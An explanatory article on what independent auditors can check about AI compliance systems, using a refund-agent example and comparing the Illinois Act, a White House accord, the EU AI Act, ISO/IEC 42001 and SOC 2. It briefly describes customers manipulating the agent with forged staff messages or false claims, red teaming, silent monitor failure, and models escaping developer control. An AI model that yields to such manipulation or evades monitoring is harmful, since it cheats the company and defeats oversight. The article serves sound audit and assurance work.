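# External audits of AI compliance systems: what independent auditors can check about robustness

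## What an external audit of an AI compliance system is

In an external audit of an AI compliance system, an independent outside party gathers evidence about how an organisation controls its AI, compares that evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The compliance system is the set of policies, roles, controls, tests and records the organisation uses to meet the rules that apply to its AI. These rules may come from legislation, published standards or the organisation's own written commitments. The rules the auditor judges against are called the audit criteria.

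Companies built compliance systems to prevent bribery and fraud before they used AI. American prosecutors judge these systems by the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which covers risk assessment, written policies, assigned responsibilities, training, channels for reporting misconduct, internal audit and the testing of controls. Prosecutors who follow this guidance also ask whether a company that uses AI monitors and tests the technology to see whether it works as intended.

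Most of a compliance file is evidence about people and procedures, such as policies and training certificates, which an outsider can read or count. The central difficulty in auditing these systems is judging how far that evidence supports a conclusion about the AI itself, such as whether it keeps behaving acceptably when a user tries to trick it.

### An example: the refund agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. The agent is a language model that can look up orders and issue payments. Most customers who write to it are honest, but some try to mislead it to get refunds that the policy does not allow, for example by reporting a delivered parcel as lost or inventing a promise from an employee.

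The company's compliance file contains two statements. The first is that every change to the agent passes a fixed 500-case test before release; there were 180 changes in the year. The second is that the agent wrongly pays at most 1% of misleading requests.

The rule in this compliance system is a policy that nobody releases a changed agent until it has passed the test. A change might be a new model, a reworded instruction or a connection to another database. A control is a specific step that should prevent or catch a failure. Here it is a gate in the release procedure, where each new version waits for a passing result, and a named release manager is responsible for it. For the test, engineers run the changed agent on 500 stored refund requests, each paired with the decision the company considers correct. Each run leaves a record with the version, the date, the score and the manager's approval.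 A complete file for the year holds 180 of these records.

The company's two statements need different evidence. The 180 records are direct evidence of what employees did before each release, but only indirect evidence of how often the agent pays people it should have turned away.

### Audits and the activities that resemble them

Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the combination of technical and process checks, partly because "audit" suggests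 something punitive that happens after a failure. The first, wider definition is more useful for compliance systems because the company in the example makes claims about both its procedure and its agent.

Much of what researchers publish as AI auditing would not count as an audit in an older field. The literature review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard or certification, and evaluation of the whole system rather than its components. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers refer to an established standard or certification. Over two thirds of the audits in those studies were concepts or proposals, so the low figure may reflect a young research field more than careless auditors. Still, without agreed criteria, two auditors can correctly assess the same refund agent and reach opposite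 conclusions.

Several neighbouring activities share methods with an external audit and sometimes its name.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | An independent outside party | A law, a standard or a written commitment | A report with a conclusion and its limits |
| Internal audit | The organisation's own audit staff | Company policy and the outside rules that apply | Findings for management and the board |
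| Model evaluation | The developer or an outside tester | A benchmark or other measure, with or without a pass mark | Measurements of what the model does |
| Red teaming | Specialists who play the attacker | The safeguards of the system, often without a pass mark | Attacks that worked, and the weaknesses behind them |
| Certification | A certification body | The requirements of a published standard | A certificate, or a refusal |
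| Government inspection | A public authority | The law | An order, a penalty or a decision not to act |

An internal auditor at the refund company could check the same 180 records by the same method as an external auditor. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the findings. An auditor from outside the company may also lack independence. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish internal, or first-party, audits from second-party audits, in which an organisation examines a supplier or another party in which it has an interest, and from third-party audits, such as those for certification. A retailer that audits the vendor of its refund software is conducting a second-party audit and has an interest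 in the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recounts from studies of early practice that many assessments called "external" were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could block publication of bad results.

A model evaluation can end with a measurement, but an audit must also reach a verdict. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. "The agent paid 14 of 600 misleading requests" is therefore a complete evaluation result. An auditor must also decide whether the 600 requests were suitable, whether the tested agent was the one customers use, and whether 14 is too many under the criteria.

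Red teaming, or adversarial testing, is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find where its safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testers who look for ways to break safety measures rather than verify that they are present. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one may only mean that the team lacked skill or imagination. The Forum concedes that even expert teams can miss new methods. An auditor can use a red team's results as evidence if the report also describes who attacked, what access they had and how long they spent.

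Certification overlaps with external auditing because an audit usually comes before the certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Firms called certification bodies give this assurance; ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A certificate's value as evidence about the refund agent depends on what was certified. Many certificates concern a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, and a company can hold one even if nobody outside it has sent the agent a request.

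Government inspectors differ from private auditors mainly in the consequences of their findings. Prosecutors who apply the U.S. Department of Justice guidance judge a company's compliance programme both at the time of an offence and when they decide on charges. Their judgment affects the form of the prosecution or settlement, the size of the penalty and any obligations the company must accept afterwards. The distinction is not sharp, since ISO counts statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits, alongside certification audits.

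### Three questions about a control

An auditor can check whether a control exists on paper, whether people followed it, and whether it achieves its purpose. Established assessment schemes contain similar divisions. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a procedure from the US standards agency for managing security and privacy risks, assessors determine whether an organisation has implemented its controls correctly, whether the controls operate as intended, and whether they produce the desired outcome. The U.S. Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with adequate resources, and whether it works in practice. The Department's question about design does not match the auditor's first question, because a badly designed control can still exist on paper. Design quality therefore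 belongs with the question about purpose.

An auditor checks whether the refund company's release test exists on paper by reading the policy and the release procedure, confirming that somebody holds the release manager's job, and looking at the 500 cases. This is quick but proves little by itself. The Frontier Model Forum points out that documentation shows how a safeguard is meant to work and gives limited insight into how it performs in operation.

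Checking whether people followed the control takes more effort. The auditor gets a list of the year's releases from the software that deploys them and looks for a passing result dated before each one. A release without such a result is a deviation, meaning a case where somebody did not follow a control or requirement. Interviews help explain what the records leave out, such as how staff handle an urgent fix when the release manager is unavailable. The auditor can also test the gate directly by submitting a harmless dummy change with a failing score, though this does not show whether a customer can fool the agent. NIST groups assessment methods into examine, interview and test, and all three are useful at this stage.

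The release test is meant to keep an agent that customers can easily fool from going live, but the records can't show whether it does. Each of the 180 entries gives the agent's score on the same 500 requests. If those requests are mostly from customers who lie about delivery dates, the agent could score perfectly all year and still pay anyone who pastes in a forged message from a supervisor. Reusing the same requests makes this worse over time, because engineers see which cases fail and fix those, and the score rises whether or not the agent has become harder to fool in general. Brundage and colleagues list this among the known hazards of auditing as Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people optimise for the measure and lose sight of what it stood for.

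An auditor who read the 500 cases carefully would find some of these gaps. If none of the cases contained a forged message, for example, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the test. But a document review cannot show how the agent behaves, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that methodology reviews miss errors that emerge only when somebody runs the system. To answer the question about purpose, the auditor therefore has to test the agent itself, with requests that its developers have not already used for tuning.

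Documented compliance is the finding, drawn from records and interviews, that the required process exists and that people followed it. Tested robustness is how well the system itself resists attacks when it is tested. A company with 180 flawless records may still have an agent that is easy to fool, while a company that skipped the required test before a dozen releases may have one that is very hard to fool, by luck or because its engineers are good. Documented compliance makes robustness more likely if the required test resembles the attacks that customers try, so the auditor has to find out how closely it resembles them.

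Readers of audit reports tend to confuse the two. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower task the auditor took on. A report that concludes the refund company "complied with its release procedure" can be accurate and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the agent is hard to cheat.

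### Robustness and robustness claims

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change, including through deliberate attack. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns attempts to cause bad behaviour, from robustness to natural changes, such as noise or a shift in the kind of data the system receives. For the refund agent, a customer with an invented story tests adversarial robustness, while a holiday season that brings unfamiliar products and clumsy translations tests robustness to natural changes.

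Robustness is always relative to a particular kind of disturbance. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity to the pictures. Passing that test doesn't show how the classifier handles blur or fog. Similarly, an agent that detects false delivery reports may still be fooled by forged messages, so an auditor who has evidence only about false delivery reports should limit the conclusion to them.

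An auditor cannot check a claim as vague as "the agent resists manipulation". If a tester finds a trick that works, the company can answer that the agent resists most tricks, or that no real customer would think of this one. A robustness claim has to be precise enough for a test to refute it, so it must state that a named system meets a set limit under stated conditions. Its parts, following Owotogbe and colleagues, are the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as a pass. The tester fixes this criterion before the test begins.

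For the refund agent, the system has to be the one in service, with its instructions, its view of the order records and its power to pay. Testing the bare language model would miss failures that arise between the parts, for example when the agent trusts a note field in the order record that customers can edit. The behaviour is the payment of refunds that the policy excludes. The conditions cover the kinds of deception, the number of messages that a customer may send, and the threat model, a term for the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Put together, the claim might read:

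> The refund agent wrongly pays at most 1% of misleading requests. This claim covers the version released with the year's last change, with the instructions and payment access it has in live use. The misleading requests contain false delivery reports, invented promises or forged staff messages. The customer may send up to five messages and knows the published refund policy but not the agent's instructions.

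A tester could write 1,000 new requests of these kinds in realistic proportions and set the pass mark at no more than ten wrong payments. If the agent makes 34 wrong payments, the rate is 3.4% and the claim has failed. If it makes eight, it passes, but because the test covers only a sample, an agent whose true rate is 1.5% would still pass about 12% of the time. A single wrong payment does not refute the claim, because the claim allows for some. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Justice does not treat one instance of misconduct as proof by itself that a compliance programme failed.

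A precise claim also makes it easier to see what the claim leaves out. The 1% limit applies to requests, but one person can make many requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a customer who makes about 70 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one wrong payment. The limit also covers only misleading requests, so an auditor who tests only the claim as the company wrote it could pass an agent that refuses every refund. A usable claim needs a second limit on how many honest customers the agent may turn away, and the refund company's file doesn't contain one.

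## What the law asks the auditor to conclude

The refund company can hire an auditor to check its 1% claim in whatever terms they agree on, but no mandate in this section would require it to. A mandate here is a law or commitment that calls for an assessment. These mandates apply to developers of the largest models or to a list of sensitive uses that doesn't include refund decisions. When a mandate applies, its wording determines what the outside assessor must conclude and therefore how much work they must do. Only some mandates require anyone outside the company to collect evidence about the AI itself.

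### The yearly audit in Illinois

The most detailed American mandate is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538). From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year for an independent audit. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that earned more than $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A company that meets this definition later has 90 days to comply. The Act does not cover a retailer that rents a model from such a developer to decide refunds.

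The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, and the protection of unreleased models from theft. The developer must also produce a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and be truthful in its public statements about risk and compliance.

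The legislature left the content of the framework to the developer and set no danger threshold or minimum strength for mitigations. It also limited the subject to catastrophes, meaning single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A model could be easy to fool in many ordinary ways that fall outside this audit.

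The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and give any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has named senior people to run them and given them the power to do so. The rest of the report covers the audit itself, including its methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

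The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially" or "material", though the auditor's conclusion depends heavily on both words. Suppose the same rule applied to the refund company, and the auditor found that 12 of the 180 changes had gone live without the required test. The company followed its rule 93% of the time, and one auditor could reasonably call that substantial compliance. Another might notice that one of the 12 untested changes gave the agent access to a new payment system, and treat that release as a material deviation. The Act leaves this judgment to the auditor and to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from a profession that has had far longer to define it.

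Section 10 does not require the auditor to test a model, but two of the developer's duties could give an auditor reason to do so. First, a developer must comply with its own framework, which may contain a promise about performance, for example that a safeguard will withstand a stated amount of expert attack. Checking that promise takes test results, though the auditor could accept the developer's own. Second, the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the most direct way to find out whether "our safeguards block weapons advice" is false would be to try to get the advice. However, the ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An auditor who applies this exception has to decide whether the developer had decent grounds for the statement. The auditor may be able to settle that from the developer's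 files, even if the statement is wrong.

An auditor can complete the Illinois audit without sending the model any requests. The law requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, which suggests that legislators expected more than a check of dates and signatures, but they did not require it.

The rules on access are consistent with the same reading. The developer must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. "Materials" describes documents and test logs better than a live model, and the Act leaves unclear whether the term covers querying one. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

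The Act is stricter about money. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee, or its amount, depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Two separate California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, address who may audit.

Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a general summary of what the auditor found, along with a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. The two state offices have a right only to the redacted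 copy. The drafters evidently thought the offices might end up with some unredacted audit reports, though, because another section of the Act exempts any they hold from public records requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the Act begins to apply. Failing to follow the framework also brings a penalty. A bad audit report does not bring one by itself, but it may be how the attorney general learns of the failure. This gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. For example, "We test safeguards before release" is safer to promise than "we release only if expert attackers fail for 200 hours". The Act slightly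 reduces this incentive by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The second outside role in Illinois

Section 10 also mentions outside assessment of the AI itself. One of the ten topics in the framework is the use of third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. In the transparency report for a new model, a large developer must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

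The Illinois General Assembly wrote rules on the compliance auditor's competence, financial independence and access, and on the content, signature and publication of the audit report, but it wrote no such rules for the evaluator of mitigations. It also did not set how often an evaluation must happen, what the evaluator has to conclude, or what the developer must do with an unfavourable result. A developer that used no outside evaluator for a new model could apparently satisfy the reporting duty by disclosing that it had not used one.

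If a developer's framework commits it to having an outside team attack the safeguards before each major release, the compliance auditor must check whether the developer did so. The auditor would look for a contract, a date and a report from the team. In the assessment of internal controls, the auditor could also discuss how competent the team was and whether the safeguards held, but the Act does not require a finding on either.

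In the refund company example, the Illinois auditor would check the release records, but nobody would have to hire an evaluator to test the 1% claim. There are fair reasons for this division. Auditors have long experience of checking whether organisations follow rules, while methods for measuring dangerous abilities change every few months, and a legislature that wrote one into law might make a poor one mandatory. Even so, some readers of a published finding of substantial compliance will want to know whether the model is safe, and the Act does not require anyone independent to assess that.

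### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page document that gives the outsider a more ambitious question to answer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

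Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports at length the wording of the accord, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. In the first layer, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that problems get fixed. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and oversees the fixes.

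Whether the auditor has to test the agent depends on what "as intended" means. If the refund company's release gate is meant to stop failing versions, the auditor can rely on the release log and a dummy release, but if it is meant to keep agents that are easily tricked away from customers, the auditor has to attack the agent. The accord supports either reading, but its text better supports the broader one, because the first layer includes an outcome (that models do not break into systems) as well as a procedure.

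Detection is also hard to judge from documents. If a monitor has raised no alarm all year, the model may have behaved well or the monitor may be broken, and the log would look the same either way. An assessor can find out which by staging a harmless break-in attempt and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. A competent assessor under the accord would therefore probably run some tests, even though the accord does not mention any.

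The accord is much weaker than the Illinois Act in its rules on who reaches the conclusion and how. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the reported wording supports her objection. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is so broad that a company could hire an accounting firm to review its control documents or a team of hackers to attack its model, and describe either as the third layer.

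Under the four layers, the outsider's report also goes to the board committee, but the company isn't required to publish it. The signatories declare that the layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Customers would have to base that confidence largely on knowing that an assessment took place.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism and described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

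Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, it must require independent audits and set standards for reporting serious safety incidents that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord's four layers contain no duty to report incidents to the government, so the accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form.

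The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some on 3 December 2026 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to the White House's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. SpaceX appears in the December list where xAI appeared in September. The dates did not change the legal position. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

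The order of these deadlines is awkward for an auditor, who may start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The company will write those standards itself, possibly after the auditor has started work. If the auditor helps write them, it will later be assessing some of its own advice. The board committees may also hold their first meeting before any auditor has findings to report.

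The White House has also changed its description of the job. In September it said the outsider would assess whether controls operate as intended, but in December it said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The accord assigns monitoring, which is continuous work, to the company's own staff, and an outsider who did it would become part of the system under audit. The December phrase may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but a company that signs an engagement letter before New Year's Eve will still have to choose between the two jobs.

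### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conclusion about robustness, but for most systems the company draws that conclusion itself. The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as biometric identification, exam grading, the screening of job applicants and credit scoring. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is itself such a product, and the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment.

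Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interactions with people and other systems. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause a mistake. These requirements cover both adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes. The article contains no numbers, so someone still has to turn "appropriate" into a limit that a test can show the system fails to meet.

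Article 17 sets requirements for the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must run a documented quality management system, with procedures for testing before, during and after development, managing risk, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The quality management system must also make clear which staff are accountable. The refund company's release policy and its 180 test records are the kind of evidence Article 17 calls for.

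Article 43 sets out who checks compliance. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside party. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15, and confirms that the design process and later monitoring match the documentation. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants can use this procedure to declare that its product is robust.

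Biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU state has designated to check products before companies sell them. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose) or the Commission's common specifications, it may assess the system itself or use a notified body. If suitable standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements along with the usual ones.

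A notified body that works under Annex VII has to reach two conclusions. It decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and it decides from the technical documentation whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. The annex sets out how far it may go for the second:

1. It examines the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
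2. If that is not enough, it may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it may make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again during those audits. This is the closest any binding mandate described here comes to requiring an outsider to test robustness, but the duty is conditional. A notified body can certify the system without running it if it finds the provider's test report convincing. This is a matter of judgment, so a cautious body and a busy one could treat the same file differently.

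Article 43 also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which roughly means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a high-risk system changed as often as the refund agent, its provider would have to decide 180 times a year whether a change was substantial.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Outside AI law, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms.

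### External evaluators in the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that Illinois regulates. Providers must evaluate and adversarially test models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can show that they meet these duties.

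Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories should have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to the signatory's own evaluations. A signatory may skip this if the model is similarly safe to another model that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The signatory includes any available evaluator reports in the model report it sends to the European Commission's AI Office, or explains why there were no evaluators.

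The code's arrangement is nearly the reverse of the one in Illinois. The code describes in some detail the outsider who tests the model, and the AI Office, a public authority, judges whether the company has complied. The evaluators measure what the model does, which provides direct evidence about robustness, but they do not have to say whether the results are good enough. The signatory sets its own risk levels and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so the code yields no independent verdict on robustness.

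### California and New York rely on documents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the model for much of the Illinois law and has applied since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send California summaries of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. As in Illinois, the framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and the transparency report must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, in the form that takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern, with a 72-hour limit for incident reports and no audit requirement.

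Under these two laws, an outsider checking whether a developer kept its promises has the developer's own documents, any incident reports that become public and whatever employees disclose. State officials can go further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims about the risks and about how well their practices work.

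That second half depends on people who can do the verifying. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the supply of capable outside assessors and workable methods, and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also argue that California must decide early how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be. This matters to auditors everywhere, because an auditor can identify almost no deviations from a framework that promises only "appropriate testing". If California officials press for precise frameworks, auditors in Illinois will benefit in 2028, since the same companies will probably publish much the same framework in both states.

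### The mandates compared

| Mandate | Conclusion required | Must an outsider test the AI? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, compliance audit | Whether the developer substantially complied with section 10, with material deviations and an assessment of internal controls | No | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois Act, third-party assessment of mitigations | None specified | No; the developer describes its own approach | 1 January 2028, with the framework |
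| White House accord (voluntary) | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Not stated, but hard to avoid in a serious assessment | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider's own conclusion that its system and quality management meet the Act | No; no outsider takes part | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Whether quality management meets Article 17 and the system meets the Act's requirements, including robustness | Only if the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body | 2 December 2027 for biometrics; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
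| EU code of practice (voluntary) | None; evaluators report their results | Yes, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | None by an outsider | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None by an outsider | No | 1 January 2027 |

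## Choosing the standard to audit against

Neither the EU AI Act nor the Illinois Act sets a numerical limit for robustness, so an auditor usually takes more detailed criteria from a published standard. The refund company can choose any standard or none, and its choice determines what the auditor examines. Most available standards do not require anyone to count how often an agent pays customers who lie.

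According to an article on AI evaluation in the Journal of Accountancy, accountants can give assurance about a company's governance or about how its AI functions, but there is no comprehensive framework for which criteria to track. The vendor therefore has to work out its own risks before the examination starts. A vendor that mainly wants to pass could choose a standard that doesn't cover its weakest point.

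### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. The organisation must decide what its management system will cover (clause 4), and its leaders must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). It must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and plan how to deal with them (clause 6). It must also provide trained staff and keep documents (clause 7), carry out the plans (clause 8), measure the results and audit itself (clause 9), and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

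Annex A adds 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers, information for users and the life cycle of an AI system. An organisation may leave some of them out, but it has to list its choices and reasons in a statement of applicability. The control closest to robustness, on verification and validation, requires the organisation to define and document how it tests its AI and which criteria it applies. The refund company can meet this control with its 500-case test and a written pass mark. The standard does not set the content of the test or the passing score.

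A certification body audits the organisation in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, check the proposed scope and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the management system works as documented. If they find a major failure to meet a requirement, the organisation must correct it before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. They carry out a full audit before they renew the certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

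Each certificate carries a scope statement, which briefly describes the activities and sites the certificate covers. If the refund company's statement reads "development of customer support software", it may leave out an agent that the finance department set up with another vendor's model. The scope statement need not name individual AI systems, so a reader who cares about the refund agent should also ask for the statement of applicability.

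The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system rather than the behaviour of agents. A reader who sees a valid certificate can reasonably believe that the company has put people in charge of AI risk, tests its AI in some planned way, and has a procedure for acting on bad results. These practices probably make a fragile agent less likely, but the certificate does not establish by how much.

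### SOC 2

A SOC 2 examination produces a report rather than a certificate. In it, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity matters most for the refund agent, because it concerns whether a system processes transactions completely, accurately and with proper authority. A company can leave out processing integrity and still truthfully tell customers it has a SOC 2 report.

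The company describes its system and the controls it relies on, and the accountant judges whether those controls suit the criteria. A Type 1 report gives this judgment for a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often three months to a year, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. In a typical announcement, Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination*, a software company reports that the examination assessed the "design and operating effectiveness" of its controls over a defined period.

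For the refund company, a Type 1 report dated 30 June would show that the release gate existed and was suitably designed on that day, but the company could have installed it the day before. For a Type 2 report on the whole year, the accountant would check a sample of the 180 changes and list any exceptions. The Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence that people followed the rule.

"Operating effectiveness" means only that the control worked as the company described it, and here the company described a gate that stops versions with a failing score. An accountant could question the design, for example because engineers have tuned the agent on the same 500 cases for years. However, the criteria do not require the accountant to write new cases and test the agent on them.

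A SOC 2 report covers a past date or period. It has no expiry date, but buyers usually expect a new one every year. A Type 2 report for a period ending in December gives no direct evidence about a model the company installs in January.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed changes that would bring AI into the criteria. Umesh lists new points of focus on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), automated decisions and other AI topics. Points of focus help a company and its accountant see what a criterion covers, but they are not separate requirements. If the AICPA adopts the proposal, accountants will have more reason to ask how the refund company deals with customers who manipulate its agent, but the agent will not have to resist any particular share of attempts. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply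 to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier.

Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) describes a separate set of draft proposals from the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, first issued in February, that would strengthen the rules on evidence and risk assessment. The changes could affect how thoroughly accountants have to check, but the board had not issued a final version by 22 August.

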